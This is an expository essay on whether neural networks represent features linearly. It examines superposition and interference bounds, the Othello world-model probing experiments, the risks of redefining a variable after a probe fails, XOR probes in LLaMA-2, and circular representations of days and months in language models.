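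The need for sparse features seems much more likely to carry over, since it arises because features in superposition interfere with each other, rather than from the details of one small network. It also suggests that superposition should be more common where features are rarer. This fits Elhage and colleagues' observation that neurons responding to several unrelated things become more frequent in the later layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, where one would expect rarer features such as floppy ears. However, researchers already knew about those neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) also write in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that it seems open whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

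### Reading a feature and computing with it

A network doesn't store features for their own sake, since later layers have to compute with them. Hänni and colleagues therefore ask how accurate a reading has to be before the network can build on it. They distinguish two properties that a feature *f* with values 0 and 1 might have:

- The feature is **linearly separable** if some vector *r* gives every input with the feature a higher reading than every input without it.
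- The feature is **ε-linearly represented** if some vector *r* (with a constant added if necessary) satisfies $|r\cdot h(x) - f(x)| < \varepsilon$ for every input *x*.

If a probe can read a feature with an error below 1/2, the feature is separable, but the converse may not hold. Suppose that activations can fall anywhere in a square centred on the origin, and that a feature is present whenever the horizontal coordinate is above zero. That coordinate separates the two groups perfectly, but it is 0.001 for some inputs with the feature and −0.001 for some without it, so very slight interference can move an activation from one group to the other.

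A network can compute with inexact feature readings if their errors are small enough. To detect whether two features are both present, a neuron can add their readings, subtract 1 and apply ReLU. If each reading is within ε of its true value (1 for present, 0 for absent), the output is within 2ε of 1 when both features are present and at most 2ε otherwise. With ε = 0.1, the output is at least 0.8 when both are present and at most 0.2 otherwise.

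Suppose that the two features in the square are a positive horizontal coordinate and a positive vertical coordinate. Three neurons can compute the smaller of the two coordinates, which is positive exactly when both features are present, so one further layer can make "both present" linearly separable. Hänni and colleagues state that no single further layer can do this, however wide it is, which seems too strong. Their argument does show that no such layer can read "both present" with an error below 1/2 on every input. The points (0.5, 0.001) and (0.5, −0.001) would need readings near 1 and 0, but a layer with finite weights can't keep its readings that far apart for points that are arbitrarily close together. Larger weights would widen the gap, but they would amplify any interference by the same factor.

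Later layers can compute with a feature only if the error in its reading stays within a bound, so a defender who blames interference for a probe's errors has to show more than that some boundary still separates the classes. Even a small error can become a problem with depth, because the bound on it doubles at each layer, from ε to 2ε. Starting from 0.1, the bound reaches 0.8 after three layers, when "both" and "not both" can no longer be told apart. Hänni and colleagues solve this by inserting layers that clean up the readings. With these layers alternating with the computing ones, a network of width *d* can compute on about $d^{1.5}$ features at a time, ignoring logarithmic factors, to almost any depth.

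If real networks clean up interference, a small change to an activation should have little effect on the output. Hänni and colleagues report that Heimersheim and Mendel found this in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Hänni and colleagues call the result weak evidence, which seems fair, since small changes might have little effect for other reasons. Still, the experiment could have contradicted the prediction, which was not an attempt to explain away a failed probe.

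A wide enough layer with random weights provably represents, for every pair of input features, whether both are present, with a small error, provided that few features are active at once. A probe could therefore find thousands of combinations that no later layer uses, which makes a successful probe weaker evidence that the network uses a feature.

### How many features fit

Garg and colleagues' bounds, which separated additive encoding from linear decoding, also limit how much interference a defender of the hypothesis can tolerate. With linear probes, the number of dimensions a layer needs grows roughly as *k*², where *k* is the largest number of features active at once.

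In the earlier estimate, the noise is $\sqrt{k/d}$, so it stays constant if the number of dimensions grows in proportion to *k*. Garg and colleagues get *k*² because they require the reading to be accurate for every possible set of *k* active features, including a set whose overlaps all have the same sign. They guarantee an error below ε by keeping every overlap below ε/*k*. For 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, their argument keeps all the overlaps below about 0.11. With an allowed error of 0.5, that guarantees correct readings for up to four active features, whereas in the random estimate the noise was still low enough with 50.

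A better arrangement of directions wouldn't help much. In a table of the overlaps between every probe and every feature, the diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each probe has to overlap strongly with its own feature. The other entries can all be tiny only if the table's rank (the number of independent rows) is high, but in a *d*-dimensional layer the rank can't exceed *d*. If *d* is too small, some probe will overlap noticeably with at least 2*k* other features. At least *k* of those overlaps have the same sign, so an input that activates those *k* features makes the probe's reading inaccurate.

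The toy networks used ReLU to filter out interference, but Garg and colleagues show that a nonlinearity in the next layer does not remove this limit. Even for features that are only present or absent, giving each probe its own threshold and an increasing activation function leaves the lower bound at the same order.

These results rule out the claim that linear probes can read every feature in a layer, whatever the combination, unless the number of dimensions grows almost with the square of the number of active features. They don't rule out the weaker claim that probes work on most ordinary text. The constants in the bounds are also unspecified, so no one can use them to show that a particular model with 4,096 dimensions is over capacity. Researchers can still test the growth across layers of different widths.

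### When the overlaps have a pattern

The $\sqrt{k/d}$ estimate assumes that where each direction points doesn't matter, as long as the directions are nearly perpendicular. Jake Mendel argued against this assumption in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (SAE stands for sparse autoencoder), published in 2024 by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

Mendel proposes a test of whether superposition explains an activation space. A person receives a list of the features and when each is active, and perhaps also the correlations between features. They are told that any nearly perpendicular set of directions will do, and they try to build a space that works as well as the original. Mendel thinks they would fail even with a perfect list, because the positions of the directions contain information that the model probably uses.

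His clearest evidence comes from Engels and colleagues, who found the days of the week arranged around a circle in calendar order. He also points to maps of the directions that sparse autoencoders find. Related features sit together on these maps, whereas they should be scattered randomly if only noise were left to explain. When researchers train a larger dictionary, one feature often splits into several narrower ones whose directions remain close.

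Superposition can partly explain why the days of the week lie on a circle. Seven mutually exclusive features represented in a plane would plausibly spread out around a circle, as they do in the toy networks. But superposition doesn't explain why the days appear in calendar order, which is one of 360 possible orders (not counting rotations and reflections). The twelve months, which Engels and colleagues also found in order, have about 20 million possible orders.

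The clustering of related features is harder to judge. In toy networks, features that exclude one another tend to have negative overlaps, yet the directions for the days of the week are similar. A defender could say that each one includes a shared component meaning "day of the week". Garg and colleagues show that features with similar directions don't necessarily interfere. Probes still work when every feature's direction includes a large common vector, as long as every probe is nearly perpendicular to that vector, although the layer needs more dimensions. If the common vector is three times as long as the individual part, the cosine between any two features' directions is about 0.9.

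It is also unclear how common such patterns are. Mendel suspects that researchers have found circles because circles in a plane are easy to see, and that much more structure remains undiscovered. A comment on *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* quotes an account of one search through thousands of plots, in which most clusters didn't seem obviously interesting. There may have been little structure to find, or two-dimensional plots may not have shown it.

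Mendel suggests that each pattern may need its own explanation, that a general theory of where directions go may supplement superposition, or that another theory may replace superposition. He gives the last possibility substantial probability. He thinks a sparse autoencoder could do well on a space that isn't made of separate directions, just as sentences about blue boats would form clusters in any space that put similar meanings close together. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a similar point about curved structures, where each sparse autoencoder feature captures only part of the curve.

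Mendel seems right that random packing is an incomplete account. This undermines the assumption that interference behaves like random noise. Ten active features with random directions in 4,096 dimensions shift the reading of another feature by about 0.05. If the ten are instead related to that feature and each overlaps with its probe by 0.1, the shifts add up to 1.0, and the probe reads an absent feature as fully present. This interference grows in proportion to the number of active features, *k*, while random interference grows with the square root of *k*. The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis can still hold, because an activation can be a sum of feature directions however those directions are arranged.

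### Checking an appeal to interference

Suppose a probe for French gets 5% of texts wrong, and a defender of the hypothesis attributes the errors to interference from other features. If the defender can name those features and estimate their directions, this explanation has several consequences.

If superposition causes a probe's errors, they should grow with the number of active features. Under random packing, going from 50 to 200 active features doubles the noise, and the noise should almost disappear on texts with very few active features. If the probe does equally badly on texts with many active features and texts with few, something else is causing its errors.

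Anyone who attributes a probe's errors to superposition should be able to predict the error on each text by multiplying every other feature's value by its measured overlap with the probe and summing the results. Researchers can estimate the feature directions on one set of texts and check the predicted errors, including their signs, on another. They can also find the feature that contributes most to an error, subtract it from the activation, and check whether the probe's output changes by the predicted amount. Because these checks use measured overlaps, they work even if the overlaps aren't random.

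Nobody has the true list of features for a real model. Elhage and colleagues cited this as the reason superposition is hard to study outside toy networks, and in 2022 they listed a statistical test for superposition as an open question. Sparse autoencoders can supply only a provisional and incomplete list. If the listed features account for most of a probe's errors, that is good evidence of interference, but if they account for none, a defender of the hypothesis can still blame features that aren't on the list.

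At that point the excuse has no limit. Take any probe *b* and any property *f*, however the network represents it, and define a new feature as

$$e(x) = b\cdot h(x) - f(x).$$

Suppose a probe for a feature *f* makes errors, and we attribute all of them to interference from another feature, *e*. The probe's reading then equals *f* plus the interference from *e* on every input. If the probe returns −0.4 for a French text that should score 1, we can say *e* was active at −1.4. No observation could contradict this, because *e* is defined as the probe's error. For *e* to count as an explanation, it would have to be sparse, as superposition requires, and there would have to be evidence for it other than the errors themselves.

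There is also a check that needs no list of interfering features. If French adds a fixed direction to the activation, and if the other features are equally common in French and non-French texts, then the difference between the average activations of the two groups is that direction:

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{French}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{not French}] = a_{\text{French}}.$$

Interference can blur a single reading, but it cancels in the difference between the two groups' average activations as the number of texts grows. With 400 active features in 4,096 dimensions, a single reading has noise of 0.31, but comparing 1,000 texts from each group cuts the noise to about 0.014. In the two-circle example from the start, French texts lie farther from the origin than other texts. If both groups are spread evenly around their circles, both averages are at the origin, and no amount of data will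 reveal a direction. A defender of the hypothesis could still suppose that other features, correlated with French, cancel its direction exactly. But then the direction should reappear in a set of texts where those correlations are different.

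## Redefining the variable after a failed probe

When interference can't explain a failed probe, a defender of the linear representation hypothesis can still argue that the probe tested for the wrong variable. The best-known example is a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for the color of each disc did badly, and later probes of the same network for a closely related property did almost perfectly. The new property seems to be the right one. But someone who can choose the property after seeing the first result can make any linear probe succeed, which raises the question of how the Othello case differs from cheating.

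### The Othello experiments

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. A single move can therefore change squares on the far side of the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because a second copy, trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of only 0.02%.

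Li and colleagues then trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons reduced the error to 1.7%. The same nonlinear probes never got below 25% on an untrained network, so they weren't simply computing the board from the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

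The linear probes performed even worse than their error rates suggest. About 53% of the squares in the data were empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and assigned each disc a random color would have an error of 0.47 × 0.5, or 23.5%. The linear probes' errors ranged from 20.4% to 23.1%, so they could detect whether a square was occupied but could identify the disc's color only slightly better than chance.

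Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Black discs are therefore "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's. These are the error rates for the two sets of labels, in percent:

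| Layer | Black/white/empty, linear probe (Li and colleagues) | Black/white/empty, nonlinear probe (Li and colleagues) | Mine/yours/empty, linear probe (Nanda and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 4.6 | not reported |

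(The last column may be out of step by a layer. Nanda and colleagues also give an accuracy of 90.9% at the point they label as the network's input, where another of their probes could tell empty squares from occupied ones only 76.8% of the time.)

### Why the label decides the result

A single occupied square is enough to show what happened. Let *s* be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *p* be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Suppose the activation is

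$$h = s\,u + p\,v,$$

where *u* and *v* are perpendicular directions of length 1. Multiplying the activation by *u* gives *s* exactly, so a linear probe for mine and yours is always right.

The disc is black when *s* and *p* have the same sign, so its color is the product *c* = *sp*, with +1 for black. A linear probe for color computes $w\cdot h + b$ for some weights *w* and some constant *b*. If the four combinations of *s* and *p* are equally common, the average product of the probe's reading and the color is

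$$\mathbb{E}[(w\cdot h + b)\,sp] = (w\cdot u)\,\mathbb{E}[p] + (w\cdot v)\,\mathbb{E}[s] + b\,\mathbb{E}[sp] = 0,$$

because *s*² and *p*² are both 1. No linear reading of the activation has any correlation with color. A linear or logistic regression trained on such data ends up ignoring the activation and giving black and white equal odds.

A classifier with a hand-picked threshold can do slightly better. With *u* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0, 1), the four possible activations are the corners of a square, and black occupies two opposite corners. A straight line can classify three of the four correctly by cutting off one corner, but no line can classify all four correctly. Black and white also have the same average activation, the origin, so comparing averages, which can recover a feature despite interference, gives no direction for color here.

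A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication itself, since

$$sp = \mathrm{ReLU}(s+p) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-s-p) - 1.$$

A nonlinear probe with two hidden neurons can compute color from two linear features, so the nonlinear probes' success was compatible with a network that stored those two features and never represented color.

The new label would not have worked on every network. If the activation had been $c\,u + p\,v$ instead, linear probes would have recovered color perfectly and failed on mine and yours, because *s* = *cp*. The two labels lead to opposite predictions about the same activations, so the experiment could have supported either one.

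### What the interventions add

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network used the board state that their nonlinear probes decoded. They picked a disc and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output changed to the opposite color. They then compared the network's top *N* predicted moves with the *N* moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting each wrongly included or omitted move as an error. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

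Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with addition. To change a disc from yours to mine, they added a multiple of the "mine" direction at each layer. This gave 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the nonlinear method and 2.72 with no intervention. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, with 0.02 errors.

The nearly identical scores of 0.10 and 0.12 don't show which label is right. The side to move is fixed in any one position, so changing a disc from black to white is the same edit as changing it from mine to yours (or the reverse, on white's turns). The success of a fixed vector favors "mine". In the formula, adding 2*u* to the activation for one of the opponent's discs makes it mine, which means black on black's turns and white on white's, whereas a vector for "black" would make it black on both. The reported average doesn't separate the two players' turns,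 but a vector that worked on only one player's turns would have left about half the cases unrepaired and given an average nearer 1.4.

### The argument that the rescue was legitimate

Nanda argues that the hypothesis yielded a real prediction. If networks represent features as directions, and a nonlinear probe can recover the board while a linear one can't, then there should be simpler linear features from which the nonlinear probe computes the board. He says Chris Olah made this prediction in advance, in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg, who expected the representation to be truly nonlinear. Wattenberg was an author of both Othello papers, so at least one person who helped rescue the hypothesis had expected its prediction to fail.

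This is some evidence for the hypothesis, but less than Nanda suggests. The claim that there is some linear feature doesn't specify which one, so a failed search would not have refuted it. Le Verrier predicted where Neptune would be, and the Othello hypothesis became comparably specific only when somebody proposed that the model represents pieces as "mine" and "yours".

The way Nanda arrived at that proposal is more reassuring. He got the idea from studying individual neurons, not from trying one label after another until a probe succeeded. He noticed a neuron that was active on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colors were reversed. Black plays the odd-numbered moves, so in both cases the neuron was responding to "D1 is yours and E2 is mine." He extended this to the whole board to get the new label, which had consequences he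 could check.

If the network represents pieces as the current player's or the opponent's, a probe trained only on black's turns should work on white's turns once its black and white answers are swapped. It mostly did, with lower accuracy in the corners, and probes trained separately on the two players' turns pointed in nearly opposite directions. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the input, that attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. Such heads would have no obvious use in a network that tracked pieces as black or white.

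The new label could simply be easier to guess. *How High Is 0.6?* (Pranjal Garg, 2026) tests this by measuring how well one can predict the board from knowing which player placed each disc, without working out which discs later changed color. (This is not the Garg who helped prove the bounds on how many features a layer can store.) This baseline scored 80% for black/white/empty and 81% for mine/yours/empty, so the new label was hardly easier to guess. The linear probe for color scored 74%, which is below the baseline, while the linear probe for mine/yours scored 99%. The mine/yours probe closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy, so it must be picking up the effects of captures and not just a record of who moved where.

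Later researchers also had an advantage over the original ones because they knew the label before they began. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained new linear probes for mine, yours and empty at the fifth layer and got 99.4% accuracy. When they removed the probes' directions from the activations and trained the probes again, accuracy fell to 33%. That figure is oddly low, since always answering "empty" should do better on ordinary positions. They take the drop to confirm that the network has no second linear copy of the board at that layer. They also report that Hazineh and colleagues found linear representations of the board even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and stronger ones in deeper networks.

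By 2025 the relative labels had become standard. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) used linear probes for the player's own discs, enemy discs and empty squares at all eight layers, and *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses the same labels to study how the network combines squares with their contents. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the experiments to seven families of models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board's layout with up to 99% accuracy. This is good evidence that other networks learn the board, but recovering the layout doesn't test whether they represent ownership as a direction.

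### A label that always fits

Suppose that somebody has a network, a probe direction *w* chosen at random, and permission to redefine the variable. They can define

$$f(x) = \mathrm{sign}(w\cdot h(x)).$$

A linear probe now reads *f* without error, even on new inputs, so the usual precaution of testing the probe on held-out data doesn't help. Redefining the variable is like blaming every error on an invented interfering feature, except that the defender invents the variable instead.

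Nobody would publish this, but less obvious versions are possible. The Othello network's activations have 512 dimensions, and a linear probe with a constant term can fit any labels on 513 activations in general position (meaning that they have no special alignment). Even on larger datasets, a researcher has many labels to try. For example, black and white could swap names at some moves and not at others. The network processes positions after each of 59 moves, which gives 2⁵⁸ different swapping rules, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, if we count a rule and its exact reverse as the same. One of these, "swap on every other move", was a reasonable choice because it follows from the rules of the game, whereas a rule that swapped at moves 7, 12 and 41 would have been hard to justify.

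It isn't quite settled that "mine" is the right description. Nanda and colleagues assigned their labels by whether the move number was odd or even. In Othello, a player with no legal move has to pass, and if the list of moves omits the pass, the odd and even move numbers switch players. Positions after a pass can therefore show whether the network tracks the player about to move or just alternates. This is a minor doubt about Othello, but it shows how a redefinition can be tested further when it has a meaning outside the probe.

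Nanda and colleagues themselves raise a harder case, a hypothetical network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. The neuron could be described as a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. They suggest that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

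They have a point about this neuron, because distance and squared distance determine each other. Setting the neuron to 9 sets the distance to 3 under either description, so replacing its value can't favor one description over the other. Adding 5 to the neuron always raises the squared distance by 5, but it raises a distance of 2 to 3 and a distance of 10 only to about 10.2. So whether the neuron is linear depends on which quantity we ask about. (Replacing a day of the week with its coordinates on a circle raises a similar question.) The best evidence would come from the later layers. Squared distance is the more useful description of the computation if they use it directly, as Newton's formula does, and distance is more useful if they take the square root first. In Othello there was more to learn from changing the variable, because ownership and color determine each other only if one also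 knows whose turn it is.

### When combinations of features are readable too

The product of *s* and *p* is an exclusive-or (XOR), a property that depends on whether two yes-or-no features differ. As the four corners of the square showed, linear probes that can read two features can't necessarily read their XOR. One would therefore expect a linear probe to find an XOR only if it were useful for the network's computation.

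Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher, set out to confirm this expectation and found the opposite, as he reports in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had suggested that language models might often represent XORs linearly, and Marks thought the claim absurd. He took short statements about the locations of cities, half of them containing "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each one. He trained linear probes on the 14th layer of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, and one of them could detect whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appeared in the text, an XOR with no obvious use to the model. Marks tried several variations, including texts that ended with "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed", and each time found a probe for the XOR with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

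As a control, he shuffled the model's weights and repeated the experiment. Probes could still detect which words were present, but not their XOR. The baseline is 75% rather than 50%, because a probe that gets three of the four combinations right already scores 75%. Training therefore seems to matter, even if no one trained the model to represent these particular combinations.

The result may not generalize. One comment on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* reports that it only partly replicated on another model, where probes reached 90% on the individual features but at most 75% on the XOR. Another reports that probes on Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, exceeded 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training. The discussion also revealed a flaw in how Marks had split his 3,000 statements into training and test sets. The flaw seems to explain some strange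 scores below 50% but not the nearly perfect ones.

Another comment proposes an explanation that would require no use for the XOR. The model may compute one feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present. In the Othello formula, this means that the direction for "mine" would shift from $u + \varepsilon t$ on black's turns to $u - \varepsilon t$ on white's, where *t* is some other direction and ε is small. The activation would then be

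$$h = s\,(u + \varepsilon p\,t) + p\,v = s\,u + p\,v + \varepsilon\,sp\,t.$$

A probe along *t* would read the color, *sp*, just because the network computed ownership a little unevenly. The signal would be weak, but a linear probe can amplify it if there isn't too much noise. This fits Marks's observation that "Alice" and "not" accounted for much more of the variation in the activations than their XOR did.

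A weak signal would also explain why linear probes often continue to work on new kinds of text. Suppose that a researcher trains a probe for *s* using only black's turns. There *sp* equals *s*, so the probe can use both *u* and *t*, and its weights will be roughly $u + \varepsilon t$. Its reading is

$$(u + \varepsilon t)\cdot h = s\,(1 + \varepsilon^2 p).$$

If the color signal were as strong as the ownership signal (ε = 1), the probe would read zero on all of white's turns and be useless there. With ε = 0.5, the reading on white's turns falls from 1.25*s* to 0.75*s*, which still has the correct sign. Marks found that a probe trained to detect whether Alice's statements were true also worked on Bob's. Probes trained on statements without "not" did worse on statements with it.

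A successful probe was already weak evidence that the network uses a feature, and these experiments make it weaker. They also make redefinition easier. If a probe for some property fails, a researcher with a list of 100 other yes-or-no properties can XOR the original property with each of them, and then with each of the 4,950 pairs. If XORs are readable for incidental reasons, some of these 5,050 combinations will pass even though the network never uses them.

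In the Othello network, though, color was an XOR of two linear features, and linear probes could hardly read it. Whatever made arbitrary XORs readable in LLaMA-2-13B was absent or very weak there. The success of linear probes for "mine" and "yours" is more impressive because such probes couldn't read every combination of features in that network.

### Conditions for changing the variable

A researcher who proposes a new variable should write down its definition, then test it on data that wasn't used to choose it. Pranjal Garg similarly recommends that researchers choose the baseline for a probe before they look at the probe's score. The definition should let someone compute the variable from the input without running the network. This requirement rules out the probe's own output but still allows arbitrary combinations such as the XOR of "Alice" and "not".

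The new variable should also make the task simpler, or have some other motivation besides the failed probe. Othello's rules are the same for both players, so the legality of a move depends only on ownership. For example, Singh and colleagues describe a diagonal with an empty square, then an opponent's disc, then one of the current player's, which makes the empty square a legal move. A network that used color instead would need one rule for black's turns and another for white's. Someone could have seen this before training any probes, though Nanda and colleagues admit that it seemed obvious only in hindsight.

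Interventions should then change the output as the new variable predicts, in cases where the old variable predicts something else. The Othello interventions met this condition only in part, since an edit to one position has the same effect under both labels. Comparing the effect of one fixed vector on black's turns and on white's would meet it fully. The probe's own output, *f*, can't pass this test because it doesn't predict which moves should become legal. An XOR that is readable by accident should also fail, since changing the XOR alone would leave the model's output roughly unchanged.

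Finally, later parts of the network should use the variable for more than one purpose or in more than one place. Singh and colleagues used short decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions, to predict the activity of individual neurons from whether each square was mine, yours or empty, which discs had just changed color, and which move came last. The trees explained at least 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons they studied in the fifth layer. They then switched off the neurons associated with a particular pattern. Excluding squares near the center, a move's probability fell to under 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of the positions where a different pattern did. Most moves stayed above that threshold, so the network has other ways of finding them, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge.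 Also fitting trees that used black and white instead of mine and yours would have compared the two labels more directly.

Nanda and colleagues likewise found that the network doesn't rely on the board alone. Towards the end of a game, it often predicted moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where it fully represented the board. Yet changing the board representation still changed the predicted moves in those positions, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988, so the network was also using the board.

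### What would have refuted linearity in Othello

Li and colleagues could have tested for a hidden linear variable without knowing about the distinction between "mine" and "yours". On black's turns, "black" and "mine" refer to the same discs, so they could have trained one linear probe on black's turns and another on white's. If either color or ownership is represented as a direction, both probes should work.

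Suppose instead that linear probes had remained at an error of about 23% under both labels, while nonlinear probes for the same positions stayed near 2% and interventions based on the nonlinear probes still changed the predicted moves. The network would then have been using the contents of each square without representing them as a direction under either label. This would have refuted the strong version of the hypothesis for this network, provided that the linear probes also failed with ample data and at every layer where the interventions worked.

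A defender could have answered by dividing the positions again, perhaps by the stage of the game or the number of discs on the board. One further justified division would be fair, and it would deserve its own test. But every division leaves fewer positions in each group, and a linear probe can fit any labels once a group has 513 positions or fewer. Researchers therefore have to decide which divisions to allow before they train the probes, and linearity has failed if none of those divisions helps.

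Nanda trained separate probes on the two players' turns in the first few days of his project. Both were almost perfectly accurate.

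## Allowing features to have more than one dimension

In the Othello network, choosing a better variable let researchers describe an apparently nonlinear feature as directions. This is harder to do for the days of the week, because several language models seem to place them in order around a circle, which takes up two dimensions however its points are labeled. A defender of the linear representation hypothesis can allow a feature to occupy a plane, or a subspace with three or more dimensions. That seems reasonable for the days of the week, but the whole activation space is also a subspace, so the defender has to set a limit on which subspaces a feature can occupy.

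### Reading the week from a circle

Put Monday at angle 0 on a circle of radius 1, and place each following day another 51.4 degrees (a seventh of a turn) around it. The activation for day *k* is then

$$h_k = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

Monday's own direction is (1, 0), so a reading along it is just the first coordinate:

| Day | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
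|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

A threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the other days, and by symmetry each of those days has a direction that separates it in the same way. Linear probes for individual days would therefore succeed. The activation for Monday is also 1 times Monday's direction, so the circle fits the 2022 formula exactly if the features are seven yes-or-no properties.

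No single direction gives the order of the week, however, because the reading along any direction rises on one side of the circle and falls on the other. At best, five consecutive days come out in the right order and the other two fall among them. A linear probe for a day's position in the week would therefore fail, even though the activation determines the day completely. The two coordinates together give the angle, and "three days later" becomes a rotation by 154 degrees. Each coordinate of the rotated point depends on both original coordinates, so a network that added days this way would have to use them together.

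The seven yes-or-no readings also have large errors when the days lie on a circle. The best linear probe for Monday, which should return 1 for Monday and 0 for every other day, is still off by 0.40 on some days, even with a constant added. For twelve months on a circle, the error rises to 0.47. Hänni and colleagues showed that later layers can compute with a feature only if the error in its reading is small, and errors this close to 1/2 leave almost no margin for further error.

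### One feature with two dimensions, or two features

Any two features span a plane, so finding a plane proves nothing. Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, therefore began by defining when a multidimensional feature is irreducible. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it in either of two ways:

- It is **separable** if the two parts are statistically independent, $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. They suggest the latitude and longitude of place names as an example.
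- It is a **mixture** if some of its points lie in fewer dimensions and never coincide with the rest, as with a set of languages of which only one can be active at a time.

Because real activations are noisy, Engels and colleagues measure the degree to which a feature splits. The separability index is

$$S(f) = \min\, I(a;b),$$

where *I* is the mutual information, the number of bits that one part reveals about the other, and the minimum runs over all ways of splitting the feature. The mixture index is

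$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\ P\!\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right).$$

In two dimensions, *M* is the largest share of the points that can fit within a thin band around one straight line. An irreducible feature has a high *S* and a low *M*.

For the ideal week, with all days equally common, the parts of any split share at least 1.95 bits of information. A band with ε = 0.1 captures at most two of the seven days, so *M* is 0.29. For comparison, *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a researcher's reading notes, reports that most groups of directions in GPT-2 score below 0.2 on the first index and above 0.4 on the second.

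Under the strict definition, however, the week counts as a mixture, because any two points lie on a line and so two of the seven days already form a lower-dimensional part. The week is irreducible only under the softened index, which requires someone to choose a cutoff. Engels and colleagues concede that the resulting degree of reducibility may be subjective.

Activations that fall between the days would support a single multidimensional feature for days of the week, since seven separate features wouldn't lead one to expect them. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lies a little towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" a little towards Tuesday. Similarly, "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

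### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features with more than one dimension, even though a single dictionary direction can't rebuild a circle. If the dictionary has two directions for the circle's plane, both have to be active almost every time. If it has more, they all share that plane. When the researchers trained a small autoencoder on an artificial circle, ten directions spread out around it, with no natural choice among them. The researchers therefore grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the planes in which the results varied most.

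In the seventh layer of GPT-2 small, they sorted about 25,000 directions into 1,000 groups and looked through roughly 500 by hand. Three showed clear circles: days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century. When they ranked all 1,000 groups by a combination of the two indices, the days came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. An equally reasonable way of combining the indices put the months 105th. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 groups and found the days and months again, but nothing else that was obviously both interesting and irreducible.

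So the indices narrow the search, but a high score doesn't guarantee an interpretable feature. The search also provides little evidence of how common multidimensional features are. Engels and colleagues don't know whether these features are rare or their method misses most of them, particularly those with more than two dimensions.

### Calendar arithmetic

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". These are the numbers of correct answers:

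| Model | Days (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it. The interventions used the other two models.

For each prompt, Engels and colleagues took the activation at the word "Monday" and reduced it to the five dimensions with the most variation. They fitted a linear probe to predict the day's two coordinates on a circle. They then replaced those coordinates with another day's, calculated from the formula for a circle, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. Because the new coordinates came from a formula, they carried no other information about the other day.

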